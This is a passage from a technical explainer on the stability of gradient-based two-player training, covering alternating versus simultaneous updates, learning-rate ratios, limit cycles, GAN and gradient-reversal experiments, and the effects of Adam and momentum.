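| 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 1.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 1.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 2.09 | 2.15 |

Up to η = 0.1, interaction does not slow the alternating players. Zhang and colleagues, who use the same game as an illustration, proved a general version of this result for equilibria where f curves upwards in every direction of θ and downwards in every direction of φ. Let κ be the largest curvature or interaction strength divided by the smallest curvature, which is 10 in the example. Close to the equilibrium, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to κ for alternating updates and κ² for simultaneous updates. Their experiments on random quadratic games matched both predictions. A computer-aided analysis also found the faster rate far from the equilibrium,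 but only for games in which the players' parameters interact through a term of the form xᵀBy.

Gradient reversal is subject to the lower learning-rate limit, the one for simultaneous updates. That limit also depends on the adversarial weight λ, which multiplies the interaction between encoder and adversary. When each has one parameter, their interaction dominates, and only the task loss adds curvature in the encoder's parameter, doubling λ at least halves the largest stable learning rate. This may explain part of the extra error that Zhao and Gordon measured at λ = 50.

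### What finite steps add to the objective

Rosca and colleagues describe the same instability as a change to the players' objectives. In ordinary training, gradient descent with learning rate η closely follows the path that infinitely small steps would take on a slightly different loss:

L + (η/4)·‖∇L‖²

The extra term favours flat regions, where gradients are small. With two players and simultaneous steps, the main model instead behaves as if it were minimising

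f + (η/4)·‖∇θ f‖² − (η/4)·‖∇φ f‖²

and the adversary as if it were minimising

−f + (η/4)·‖∇φ f‖² − (η/4)·‖∇θ f‖²

In each line, the middle term reduces the player's own gradient, as in ordinary training. The last term, which ordinary training lacks, increases the opponent's gradient. On f = xy, the gradient with respect to y is x, so the last term in the first player's objective is −(η/4)x², which pushes x away from zero. The second player's objective pushes y away from zero in the same way, which produces the outward spiral.

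When the players alternate steps with equal learning rates, the last term changes sign for the player that moves second. That player is pulled inwards by as much as the first is pushed outwards, so the orbit on xy stays bounded. In general, the sign changes when the first player's learning rate is more than half the second's.

These corrections can decide whether a run converges. Rosca and colleagues give an example in which curvature pulls one player towards the solution and pushes the other away equally strongly, so infinitely small steps would circle for ever. At a learning rate of 0.2, the corrected equations predict that simultaneous steps spiral outwards and alternating steps slowly spiral inwards, and both matched the actual runs. The equations leave out errors of order η³ per step, so they become unreliable at large learning rates.

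To test this on real networks, Rosca and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 using SGD without momentum. They measured quality by Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier finds the generated images recognisable and varied. With the original zero-sum loss, simultaneous updates did much worse than alternating ones and produced no useful model at most of the learning rates they tried. A numerical method that follows the path of infinitely small steps more closely also did better than simultaneous updates. Adding penalties to cancel the two terms that increase the opponent's gradient improved on simultaneous updates too. With these penalties, the best SGD runs matched the peak score of about 7.5 that the same networks reached with Adam, but needed more iterations.

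Those comparisons used the best 10% of models from a search over learning rates and five random seeds. When Rosca and colleagues repeated the best penalised setting with 50 seeds, the mean score was 5.61 with a standard deviation of 2.34. More than half the runs scored above 7, so the low mean came from a minority that failed badly. Clipping each gradient component to between −0.1 and 0.1 lifted about another 10% of runs above 7, which suggests that unusually large gradients caused some of the failures.

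The benefit of alternating updates also depends on the loss. With the non-saturating generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, Rosca and colleagues found little difference between simultaneous and alternating updates. Zhang and colleagues did find a difference with another common GAN loss, the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. With SGD on CIFAR-10, alternating updates converged faster and reached a lower (better) FID. With AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, the final scores were similar, but alternating updates reached them in many fewer iterations. Alternation is therefore a reasonable default for GANs, but the size of its benefit in one game is hard to predict from results in another.

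### Curvature in only some directions

An equilibrium can be stable even if f is flat in most directions. The smallest example is f = ½ax² + bxy, where only the first player has curvature. When b is much larger than a, the eigenvalues of J are approximately −a/2 ± ib. Rotation keeps turning displacement in y into displacement in x, where the curvature reduces it. With a = 1 and b = 10, the learning-rate limit for simultaneous steps is 0.01, about half the limit when both players have curvature.

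Wang and Chizat (2023) proved in *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games* that this holds much more widely. The interaction part A rotates the players in a set of planes. If every plane has some overlap with the directions in which S has curvature, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts and small enough steps converge. When S is not zero, this condition holds for almost every interaction between the players. In one of their examples, xᵀPy with a random matrix P, adding curvature to a single coordinate of x was typically enough to make descent-ascent converge.

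Convergence is also faster than experience with minimisation would suggest. In minimisation, the direction with the least curvature sets the rate, and gradient descent makes no progress along a completely flat direction. Wang and Chizat found that when interaction dominates and the curvature is well spread out, the rate in a game typically depends on the average curvature instead.

The average can still be very small. If each player has 1,000 parameters and only one of the 2,000 has curvature a, that curvature is spread across 1,000 planes of rotation. With randomly oriented interactions, the expected pull in the least damped plane is at most a/2,000. The largest stable learning rate shrinks with this pull, so a run can be stable in theory but need steps too small to be practical. The theorem also applies only near a local Nash equilibrium, and Wang and Chizat assume that J is invertible,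 which excludes equilibria that form a continuous family. Networks with more parameters than they need often have such families, because different parameter settings can compute the same function.

### Why a run may not come back

The eigenvalues of J describe the dynamics only near an equilibrium, so they do not determine whether a run that starts elsewhere will reach it, or whether a run that has left will return. In minimisation, a small enough gradient step lowers the loss wherever the gradient is not zero, so the run cannot loop. In a game, one player raises f while the other lowers it, so no single quantity has to fall and the run can loop.

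Adding a small amount of curvature to xy is enough to create a permanent loop. Let

f(x, y) = xy + g(x) − g(y), with g(u) = u⁴/4 − 0.05u²

Close to zero, g curves the wrong way and pushes both players outwards. Further out, the u⁴ term takes over and pulls them back. With very small steps, the squared distance from the origin, r² = x² + y², changes at a rate of

2·(0.1r² − x⁴ − y⁴)

The sum x⁴ + y⁴ lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴, so the distance r grows whenever it is below 0.32 and shrinks whenever it is above 0.45. The gradients are zero only at the origin, so a run that starts anywhere else ends up circling in the ring between these distances, on a limit cycle. Unlike the circles of the original game, this cycle attracts runs from both sides, so they return to it after a small disturbance.

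Hsieh and colleagues proved that such loops can trap a wide class of methods when gradients are noisy and learning rates shrink towards zero. The result covers simultaneous updates, alternating updates, and several steps by one player for each step by the other. It even covers extragradient methods, which do converge in the xy game when the gradients are exact. As the learning rate falls, all of these methods follow the same underlying flow, and they can converge to any set that attracts it. In minimisation, such a set consists of points where the gradient is zero, but in a game it may contain no such points. Hsieh and colleagues call an attracting set without them a spurious attractor.

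They describe two other ways a run can go wrong. An unstable equilibrium may lie inside an attracting loop, so a run that leaves the equilibrium stays nearby without settling. Or a stable solution may lie inside an unstable loop. A run that starts inside this loop would reach the solution if its gradients were exact, but enough noise can push it across the loop, and the flow outside then carries it away from the solution.

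A barrier of this kind would explain why lowering the learning rate after a collapse sometimes fails. A high rate can push a run out of the region that leads to a good solution. Lowering the rate then makes the run follow the flow more closely, but from its new position the flow may not lead to that solution. Restoring a checkpoint from before the collapse and continuing at the lower rate would put the run back inside the region. Hsieh and colleagues demonstrate these traps in games with only two variables, so their results show that the traps can exist but not how often neural networks fall into them.

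Cycling depends on the adversary keeping its parameters from one step to the next. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, avoid this by restarting the adversary's search from scratch for every model update. Their gradient for the model also accounts for how the search's result changes with the model's parameters. The model then descends a single function, the loss that the search would find, and they prove that it makes almost steady progress on average and has no limit cycles. PGD training also restarts its search at every batch, but it treats the perturbation as fixed when it updates the classifier, so the proof does not carry over directly. Fiez and colleagues observe that descent-ascent seems to work well in some cases of adversarial training but is highly unstable for GANs, whose discriminators keep their parameters between steps.

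## How the ratio of learning rates affects stability

An adversary that keeps its parameters between steps can behave almost like one that searches afresh if its learning rate is much higher than the main model's, because it gets close to its best response before the model has moved far. The model then approximately descends a single function, the loss against that best response, and small gradient steps on a single function do not cycle. The learning-rate ratio τ determines how close this approximation is.

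### A game that needs a faster adversary

Consider the game

f(x, y) = −½x² + 2xy − ¼y²

where x minimises f with learning rate η and y maximises it with rate τη. Both gradients vanish only at the origin, which is not a local Nash equilibrium because f curves downwards in x. It is a local minimax point, however: y's best response to any x is y = 4x, and f(x, 4x) = 3.5x², so x does best at zero when y responds.

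For small steps, the game Jacobian is

| | Small change in x | Small change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on x's update | 1 | −2 |
| Effect on y's update | 2τ | −τ/2 |

Its trace is 1 − τ/2 and its determinant is 3.5τ. A two-variable system settles when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. The determinant is always positive here, so stability depends on the trace. The 1 in the trace comes from x's own term, which drives x away from zero, and the −τ/2 comes from y's own term, which drives y back towards zero. At equal rates the x term is larger and the players spiral outwards. The two terms cancel at τ = 2, and above 2 the players spiral inwards.

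Lowering both learning rates equally does not stabilise this game. At τ = 1 and η = 0.01, the distance from the origin grows by a factor of roughly 14 in 1,000 steps. At η = 0.001, it grows by a factor of roughly 12 in 10,000 steps, which cover the same amount of training. Only a change in the ratio can stabilise the game, which diverges even with infinitely small steps, unlike the game xy, which diverges only because its steps have finite size.

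Steps of finite size also limit η. For ratios between 2 and about 60, the players still circle as they approach the origin, and they converge if

η < (τ − 2)/(7τ)

When τ is above about 60, the eigenvalues are real and the circling stops. The limit on η then falls towards 4/τ, because y's learning rate is τη, and gradient ascent on a function with curvature ½ overshoots by more each step if the learning rate exceeds 4. The last column below shows the factor by which the distance shrinks per step in the long run, at the best η for each ratio.

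| τ | Largest stable η | Factor per step at the best η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None | Diverges |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 0.114 | 0.941 |
| 30 | 0.133 | 0.730 |
| 60 | 0.133 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.646 |
| 1,000 | 0.0041 | 0.971 |

If η is fixed at 0.1 and only the adversary's rate changes, the game converges for ratios between about 6.7 and 65 and diverges outside that range. It can still converge at a ratio of 1,000, but only if the model's steps are so small that progress is slow.

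### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The oldest relevant result is a theorem Borkar proved in 1997 for pairs of learning processes that run at different speeds. Heusel and colleagues applied it to GANs. The theorem requires both learning rates to shrink over time, slowly enough that their sums are infinite but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite. The generator's rate must also become negligible compared with the discriminator's, so τ, the discriminator's rate divided by the generator's, must grow without bound. For example, rates of 1/n for the generator and 1/n^0.6 for the discriminator at step n give a ratio of 16 after 1,000 steps and 251 after a million.

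The theorem also requires parameters that stay bounded and gradients that are smooth. The smoothness condition rules out networks that use the common ReLU activation. For each fixed generator, the discriminator must have a stable solution that shifts smoothly as the generator changes. The generator must have a stable solution when the discriminator stays at its solution for the current generator. If all the conditions hold, training that starts close enough to these solutions converges with probability one.

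Heusel and colleagues describe the end point as a local Nash equilibrium, but these conditions don't imply that it is one. In the game above, y settles at 4x for any fixed x, and x settles at zero when y adjusts fast enough to stay near 4x, yet the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. The conditions imply only that the model has settled against an adversary that responds to it.

Engineers normally choose one ratio and keep it fixed, rather than letting it grow forever. In *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, Fiez and Ratliff (2020) proved that each strict local minmax point has a finite threshold τ*. For any fixed ratio above τ*, descent-ascent with small enough steps converges to the point from nearby. At such a point, f curves downwards in every direction of the adversary's parameters φ, and the loss against the adversary's best local response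 curves upwards in every direction of the model's parameters θ. Apart from degenerate cases, no other kind of point remains stable at all high ratios. The result also holds with noisy gradients if both learning rates shrink together at a constant ratio.

A strict local Nash equilibrium has a threshold of zero, so it is stable at any ratio if the steps are small enough. Near such an equilibrium, a faster adversary may be a disadvantage. For example, in the game ½x² + 10xy − ½y², raising the ratio from 1 to 10 lowers the model's largest stable learning rate from 0.0198 to 0.0109.

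Too low a ratio can also make a run converge to a bad point. One of Fiez and Ratliff's examples contains a pair of variables that behaves, up to scale, like

f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + ½y²

At the origin, y is at the minimum of the function it is trying to raise, so a small move in either direction would help it. The trace is τ − 2 and the determinant is 2τ, so training still settles there at equal rates (τ = 1), but the origin becomes unstable when τ exceeds 2. The losses in a run with equal rates may therefore stop changing while the adversary is performing badly.

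Fiez and Ratliff show how to calculate τ* exactly, but this requires the second derivatives of f at the solution, which an engineer does not know before training. No universal value can replace it, because for any fixed ratio, as Jin and colleagues proved, some function has a strict local minimax point that is unstable at that ratio. In the first game, for example, changing the last term from −¼y² to −0.005y² weakens the pull on y and raises the threshold from 2 to 100.

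Jin and colleagues also showed which points training can find as the ratio goes to infinity. The stable points are then the strict local minimax points, plus possibly some degenerate ones where f is flat in some direction of φ. This describes only local behaviour, and a fast adversary that follows its gradient climbs the nearest peak, which may not be the highest. In their example

f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos(y)

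on a bounded range, the adversary has equally good responses to x = 0 at y = π and y = −π. Moving x in either direction makes one of them better for the adversary, so x = 0 is the model's best choice. But an adversary near π stays there, and the gradient of f with respect to x is then about 0.63, so the model keeps lowering x. Its loss appears to fall, although an adversary at −π would be raising it.

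None of these theorems rules out limit cycles far from a solution, or says how close to a solution a run must start.

### GAN experiments with separate learning rates

Heusel and colleagues tested separate learning rates on DCGAN, a convolutional GAN, and WGAN-GP, which uses a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. They trained both with Adam and ran each setting eight times. The table compares the best FIDs from separate rates with the best from a single shared rate. In both cases, they tuned the rates and the length of training. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and LSUN contains photographs of bedrooms.

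| Network and data | Discriminator's rate | Generator's rate | τ | FID | Shared rate | FID with shared rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 12.5 | 0.0005 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 36.9 | 0.0001 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, LSUN | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 57.5 | 0.00005 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 3 | 24.8 | 0.0001 | 29.3 |
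| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 3 | 9.5 | 0.0001 | 20.5 |

Separate learning rates gave a better FID than a shared rate every time. With DCGAN, runs with a shared rate made faster progress at first, but on CelebA and LSUN every such run eventually diverged. The published FIDs for another dataset, of house numbers, are identical to those for CelebA, which may be a mistake.

These gains do not show that the discriminator should be faster. In the DCGAN runs with separate rates, its learning rate was 5 to 50 times lower than the generator's. In the WGAN-GP runs, its rate was three times higher than the generator's, but it took one step per generator step instead of the five it took in the comparison runs. With small steps, five steps at the shared rate move a network further than one step at three times that rate, so the discriminator probably moved less per generator update in the better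 runs.

Heusel and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the theory, because how much one player disturbs the other depends on the losses, the optimiser, the size of the gradients and the design of each network, as well as the learning rate. When they trained DCGAN on CelebA with both rates at 0.0005, the discriminator's loss fell while the generator's rose. They recommend searching for the two rates independently, which is sensible. But if ratios of 0.02 and 3 both fit the theory, the experiments cannot confirm it, although they do show that tuning two rates can work better than tuning one.

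A two-variable test in the same paper supports this reading. With noisy gradients, x minimised and y maximised

f(x, y) = (1 + x²)(100 − y²)

With equal learning rates for x and y, training diverged at 0.01 and converged slowly at 0.001. It converged faster with a rate of 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y. Near the solution at the origin, the curvature is 200 in x and 2 in y, and the interaction between the two disappears. The stability limit for x on its own is therefore 2/200, or 0.01, which explains the divergence at that rate without any appeal to game dynamics. The unequal rates shrink both variables by 2% per step. They work because each rate suits the curvature in its own variable, as it would in two separate minimisation problems.

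Other parts of a GAN can change the effect of the ratio. BEGAN, a GAN that adjusts its training to keep the two players' losses in a fixed proportion, did equally well with shared and separate learning rates. Fiez and Ratliff report a trade-off on CIFAR-10 and CelebA between the ratio and the strength of a gradient penalty on the discriminator, so the best value of each depends on the other.

### Learning rate, number of steps and adversarial weight

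Engineers can increase the adversary's influence on training by raising its learning rate, giving it more steps for each model step, or raising the adversarial weight λ. These changes have different effects. Under SGD, the encoder moves by −η(∇T − λ∇A), where T is the task loss and A is the adversary's loss. The adversary moves by −τη∇A, where τ is the ratio of its learning rate to the encoder's, and it may take k such steps in a row.

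| What the engineer raises | Effect on the adversary's update | Effect on the encoder's update | Effect on the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's learning rate | Longer steps | None directly | None |
| Steps per model step, k | More steps of the same length | None directly | None |
| Adversarial weight, λ | None, or longer steps in Ganin and colleagues' version | Stronger push against the adversary | Can move it |

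Jin and colleagues note that when steps are small, raising the adversary's learning rate k times has nearly the same effect as giving it k steps, but with larger steps the two differ. Suppose the adversary's objective has curvature ½ and the model stays still. Ten steps at a rate of 1 reduce the adversary's distance from its best response to 0.1% of the starting value, because each step halves it. One step at a rate of 10 overshoots and leaves the adversary four times as far away as it started. Extra steps are therefore safer than a higher rate once the adversary is near its own stability limit, but ten steps need ten gradient calculations instead of one.

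Jin and colleagues prove that the model converges towards a point where the worst-case loss is nearly flat if the extra steps always bring the adversary within ε of the highest possible value of f. The error grows with ε. Gradient steps may not meet this condition, because they may find only a nearby peak. Fiez and colleagues avoid the condition by having the model minimise the loss that the adversary's steps actually reach. Computing each gradient then takes at most about twice as much computation as evaluating this loss.

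Raising λ can increase the task loss at the solution itself, and changing the ratio of learning rates cannot undo that increase. Raising λ also strengthens the interaction between the model and the adversary but, except in Ganin and colleagues' version, does not help the adversary keep up with the model.

A small game shows the difference. Let T = ½x² and A = ½y² − 10xy, with simultaneous updates and equal rates. At λ = 1 this is the game ½x² + 10xy − ½y² again, in which a tenfold rise in the adversary's rate lowered the model's largest stable learning rate from 0.0198 to 0.0109. A tenfold rise in λ lowers it to 0.0020, or to 0.0011 in Ganin and colleagues' version. An engineer who raises λ because the adversary seems weak may therefore make the run unstable without improving the adversary. (All of this assumes SGD, since Adam rescales gradients and so changes what a weight on a loss does.)

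### When the adversary is too strong

When the adversary is confident, the encoder receives a small gradient under the reversed loss and a large one with flipped labels, and the gap widens as the adversary's weights grow. For a logistic adversary with weights w, the margin is ‖w‖ when the features have length 1 and point in the direction that makes the adversary most confident in the right answer. If the adversary can separate the two groups perfectly, it can keep lowering its loss by increasing its weights, and a higher learning rate makes them grow faster. The table shows the size of the gradient with respect to the encoder's features at λ = 1.

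| Size of the adversary's weights | Push with the reversed loss | Push with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 4.97 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 10.0 |

Under gradient reversal, the encoder then learns the task and stops hiding the attribute. With flipped labels, the gradient from a strong enough adversary overwhelms the task gradient, which is bounded by the size of the task head's weights, and the task loss can rise. A ratio that works with one encoder loss may therefore fail with the other.

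The convergence theorems do not remove this danger, because they describe training near a solution. A good adversary still provides a useful gradient there, but it may not early in a run. Fiez and Ratliff warn that when the two learning rates shrink at different speeds, as Borkar's theorem requires, the faster player can settle too quickly and stall progress. In a GAN, this can cause vanishing gradients, mode collapse or a failure to converge. This fits the mode collapse that Sidheekh and colleagues produced by giving the discriminator extra steps.

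### Adjusting the adversary's rate during training

The best ratio may change during a run, as the adversary gets ahead or falls behind. Hazimeh and Ponomareva (2023), in *Mind the (optimality) Gap*, designed a scheduler that adjusts the adversary's learning rate at every batch and leaves the main model's fixed. It relies on the fact that the adversary's loss in an ideal GAN is known in advance. For the original GAN loss, this ideal value V* is log 4, or 1.39. (This adds the average loss on real data to the average on generated data. The average over both is 0.69, the usual figure for guessing between two classes.)

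The scheduler keeps a running average V of the adversary's loss, in which each new batch has a weight of 5%. It then multiplies the adversary's base learning rate by

2^((V − V*)/(0.1·V*)), up to a maximum of 2, if V is at or above V*

0.1^((V* − V)/(0.1·V*)), down to a minimum of 0.1, if V is below V*

The scheduler therefore raises the learning rate by 41% when the loss is 5% above the ideal, and doubles it when the loss is 10% or more above. It cuts the rate to 32% of its base value when the loss is 5% below the ideal, and to a tenth when the loss is 10% or more below. If both players have the same base rate, as Hazimeh and Ponomareva recommend, the ratio τ stays between 0.1 and 2. The scheduler can slow a strong adversary much more than it can speed up a weak one, and it would not stabilise a game that needs a ratio of 10.

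They tested the scheduler by training more than 25,000 GANs with Adam, using three losses and four image datasets. For each combination, they tried 100 random settings, chose the best, and trained with it 100 more times from different starting weights. The table shows the mean FID without and with the scheduler. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Loss | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
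|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 1.4 → 1.2 | 12.4 → 12.0 | 42.1 → 41.1 | 16.5 → 15.0 |
| Least-squares | 1.3 → 1.3 | 12.2 → 12.1 | 68.1 → 40.9 | 40.6 → 14.5 |
| Wasserstein | 1.1 → 1.0 | 13.8 → 11.6 | 49.9 → 41.8 | 23.4 → 17.1 |

The scheduler improved results most with the least-squares loss on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, because it avoided a few very bad runs; Hazimeh and Ponomareva saw none when using it. On CelebA, a GAN with the scheduler needed only a tenth as many trial settings to reach the same quality as one without it. The scheduler also did better for most tuning budgets when the researchers tuned the two base rates separately, so its benefit does not come only from having unequal rates. But they kept the version of each run with the best FID on validation images, so the results do not show whether training was still stable at the end.

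Allowing the adversary's learning rate to rise tenfold instead of twofold could make training unstable. With the least-squares loss, correcting very small deviations from the ideal loss, V*, too sharply held the loss almost constant and prevented the GAN from learning. A loss near V* does not prove that training succeeded, because a GAN whose weights are all zero has the ideal loss without any training.

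For gradient reversal, the target loss is less certain. λ limits how strongly the encoder is trained to hide the domain, so the adversary's loss at the solution may be below log 4. Hazimeh and Ponomareva therefore tuned V* between half of log 4 and log 4. They trained digit classifiers with plain SGD on labelled MNIST images and unlabelled images from MNIST-M, a version with altered backgrounds, and measured accuracy on MNIST-M. The scheduler raised mean accuracy by about 0.7%. Over 100 runs, the range containing the middle half of the accuracies was about 40% narrower, and the worst run improved by 3%. They used labelled MNIST-M images to tune both methods and to choose when to stop training, but an engineer adapting a classifier to unlabelled data would not have those labels.

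## What Adam changes when there are two players

The stability limits worked out so far apply to plain gradient steps. Adam divides each parameter's step by √v̂, which measures the size of that parameter's recent gradients, and follows m̂, an average of past gradients, instead of the current gradient. The division changes how fast each player learns and how the encoder balances the task against the adversary, and the averaging makes circling worse.

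### Scaling a loss

Multiplying the adversary's own loss by ten makes its gradients ten times larger. Under SGD, its steps also become ten times larger, which has the same effect as raising the learning-rate ratio τ tenfold. Under Adam, m̂ and √v̂ both grow tenfold, so the factor cancels. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives the general rule that rescaling the whole loss leaves Adam's update unchanged. The rule fails only when gradients are so small that ε matters, or for a while after the scale changes mid-run.

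With Adam, engineers therefore have to set τ through separate learning rates. A single Adam optimiser with one learning rate for all the networks gives τ = 1, whatever weight the adversary's loss has. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) similarly reports that when a network learns several tasks with a separate Adam optimiser for each, scaling a task's learning rate works but scaling its gradients is ineffective.

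Under SGD, raising the adversarial weight λ speeds up the adversary in Ganin and colleagues' version of gradient reversal. Under Adam, the same cancellation prevents this, so their version behaves like Elazar and Goldberg's.

λ still matters in the encoder, where the two gradients add together before Adam rescales them. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, call this a partial invariance: the weights on the losses cancel in each task's own head but not in the shared layers. However, λ does something different there under each optimiser. Take an encoder weight on which the task gradient is 1 and the reversed gradient is −λ. At λ = 10, SGD moves the weight by η for the task and by 10η the other way for the adversary. Adam's whole step has length η, of which the task contributes only η/9, against 10η/9 for the adversary. Raising λ under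 SGD leaves the task's pull as it was and adds to the adversary's, whereas under Adam it weakens the task's pull. The same λ therefore does not give the same training under both optimisers.

### When the task gradient fades

As a network learns its task, the task gradient usually shrinks. The reversed gradient may not, because the adversary keeps learning. For example, one encoder weight might have a task gradient of 1 and a reversed gradient of −0.1. The total is 0.9, so both optimisers move the weight in the direction that helps the task. If the task gradient later falls to 0.05 while the reversed gradient stays at −0.1, the total becomes −0.05, and both optimisers move the weight in the opposite direction, which hurts the adversary.

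Under SGD, the new step is 0.05/0.9 of the old one, or about 6%. Adam's step also starts at about 6%, because √v̂ still reflects the old gradients. As their weight in v̂ decays, the step grows back to full size, now in the adversary's direction. The table shows the step as a share of its size before the change, with β2 = 0.999.

| Steps after the change | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
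| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 3,000 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

With β2 = 0.99, the same growth takes a tenth as many steps. An encoder trained with Adam can therefore seem to have learned its task, then start to get worse at it thousands of steps later.

One limit on the damage is that Adam does not change the point at which the two gradients cancel. If the weight moves far enough for the task gradient to rise to 0.1, both optimisers stop there, provided that the adversary's gradient has stayed the same. Noise also weakens the effect, because v̂ includes the gradient's variation from batch to batch. If the standard deviation of this noise stays at 0.5, Adam's step falls to 11% of its earlier size and stays there, only about twice the fraction left of SGD's step. The full effect occurs only if the noise shrinks along with the task gradient.

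The measurements closest to the two-player case come from networks that learn several compatible tasks. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* describes a test with three synthetic data sources whose losses had very different scales. Under SGD, the source with the smallest scale took about 50 times as long to learn as the one with the largest. Adam reduced that ratio to about 10, with roughly 105 steps for the smallest and 10 for the largest. This is consistent with Adam enlarging the weaker gradients once the strongest has shrunk.

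Enlarging weak gradients is an advantage when the tasks are compatible. Elich and colleagues compared Adam with SGD plus momentum on images of streets and of indoor scenes, using two network designs and choosing the best of ten learning rates for each method. They then counted the Pareto-optimal runs, meaning those for which no other run did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Adam produced 42 of these and SGD 7. But when one of the tasks is to defeat an adversary, enlarging a weak gradient may be undesirable. *Discovery of Visual Semantics by Unsupervised and Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2017) warns that adaptive optimisers amplify small gradients, which can help or damage what a network learns.

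Keeping separate Adam averages for each task, a common remedy for unequal tasks, would make matters worse here. *AdaTask* (2022) proposes this because one task can dominate Adam's averages in the shared layers and so set the step size for all of them. In the example above, separate averages would turn the task gradient of 1 and the reversed gradient of −0.1 into equal and opposite steps. These would cancel from the start, so the weight would not learn the task. Scaling the reversed gradient by λ would not prevent this, since Adam would divide λ out again. λ would have to multiply the adversary's step after that division.

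None of these experiments trained a network against an adversary. They support the mechanism, but they do not show how much it raises the task loss under gradient reversal.

### When a gradient suddenly grows

v̂ changes slowly, which causes a different problem when gradients jump. If a parameter's gradients have been small for a long time, √v̂ is small too, so Adam divides a sudden large gradient by a number that is still too small.

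The table shows how far the parameter moves when the gradient becomes much larger and stays that way. Distances are in multiples of η, the parameter's normal step under a steady gradient.

| β1 | β2 | First step after the jump | Longest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With the default settings (first row), the longest step comes about 12 steps after the jump. Over the first 100 steps, the parameter travels more than four times as far as it normally would. A high β1 shortens the early steps because m̂ also takes time to respond. Without that averaging, the first step is ten times longer.

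Adversarial training can easily produce such jumps. Under gradient reversal, the push from the logistic adversary described earlier grows about 150-fold when its margin goes from 5 (confidently right) to −5 (confidently wrong). SGD's step would also grow 150-fold, but from a very small size. Adam's steps were already full-sized, so a step even a few times longer may be too long. However, Adam's steps have an upper limit, about 7.3η at the default settings, whereas SGD's step grows without limit as the gradient does.

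Researchers have traced loss spikes in ordinary training to this cause. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) found an out-of-date v̂ in the layer that first processes image patches, and lowering β2 reduced the spikes. *COPUS* (2026) reports spikes in language model training when the batch size and learning rate rise together while v̂ still reflects the old gradients. Those spikes passed within a few steps. With an adversary, a short spike could have longer-lasting effects, because the adversary's next updates respond to an encoder that has just changed a lot.

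Adam's loss can spike without a jump in the gradient. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) shows that this can happen after a steady fall in the loss, even on simple quadratic functions with very small learning rates. As the gradients shrink, so does the divisor, until the steps are too long for the curvature. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) reports that spikes become more frequent late in training, when the gradients in most layers have fallen below ε.

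Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, measured how v̂ affects a shared encoder when its objective changes. Their networks compressed two noisy signals into two numbers, from which separate heads reconstructed both signals. During training, the researchers let one network observe the first signal more precisely, and for another they gave errors on that signal more weight. The two networks ended up equally accurate. Both then received the same ten updates favouring the second signal.

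| Network | Error on first signal | Error on second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with precise observations | 0.40 → 0.59 | 0.81 → 0.57 |
| Trained with weighted errors | 0.40 → 0.48 | 0.82 → 0.70 |

The first network lost more of what it had learned. When Takahashi and colleagues reset Adam before the ten updates, the difference between the networks almost disappeared. When they swapped the networks' values of v but not their weights, the other network changed more. Networks with similar losses can therefore differ greatly in how far the next few steps will move their encoders.

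A follow-up experiment is closer to gradient reversal. Networks that saw both kinds of observation in every batch later shifted much further than networks that saw them in separate batches (0.29 against 0.16 on the paper's scale, which compares the errors on the two signals). A likely reason is that opposing gradients within a batch partly cancel before Adam squares them, which leaves v small. Gradient reversal also adds the encoder's task and reversed gradients before Adam squares them. If these have been balanced for a long time, √v̂ may be small, and any imbalance then produces long steps.

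### Momentum feeds the circling

Momentum helps in minimisation because successive gradients often point in similar directions, but when two players circle a solution, the gradient direction keeps changing. The previous step pointed along the circle at the players' old position, so from their new position it points slightly outwards. Momentum repeats part of that step, which pushes the players further from the solution.

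Take the game f = xy with simultaneous steps and η = 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, the distance from the solution grows to 1.05 times its starting value without momentum, and to about 2.5 times with β1 = 0.9. For small learning rates, momentum multiplies the rate of growth by (1 + β1)/(1 − β1), which is 19 at β1 = 0.9.

If repeating part of the last step does harm, subtracting part of it might help. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, studied this on games of the form xᵀBy, with momentum added to SGD:

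| Updates | Positive momentum | No momentum | Negative momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Diverge | Diverge | Diverge |
| Alternating | Diverge | Stay bounded | Converge |

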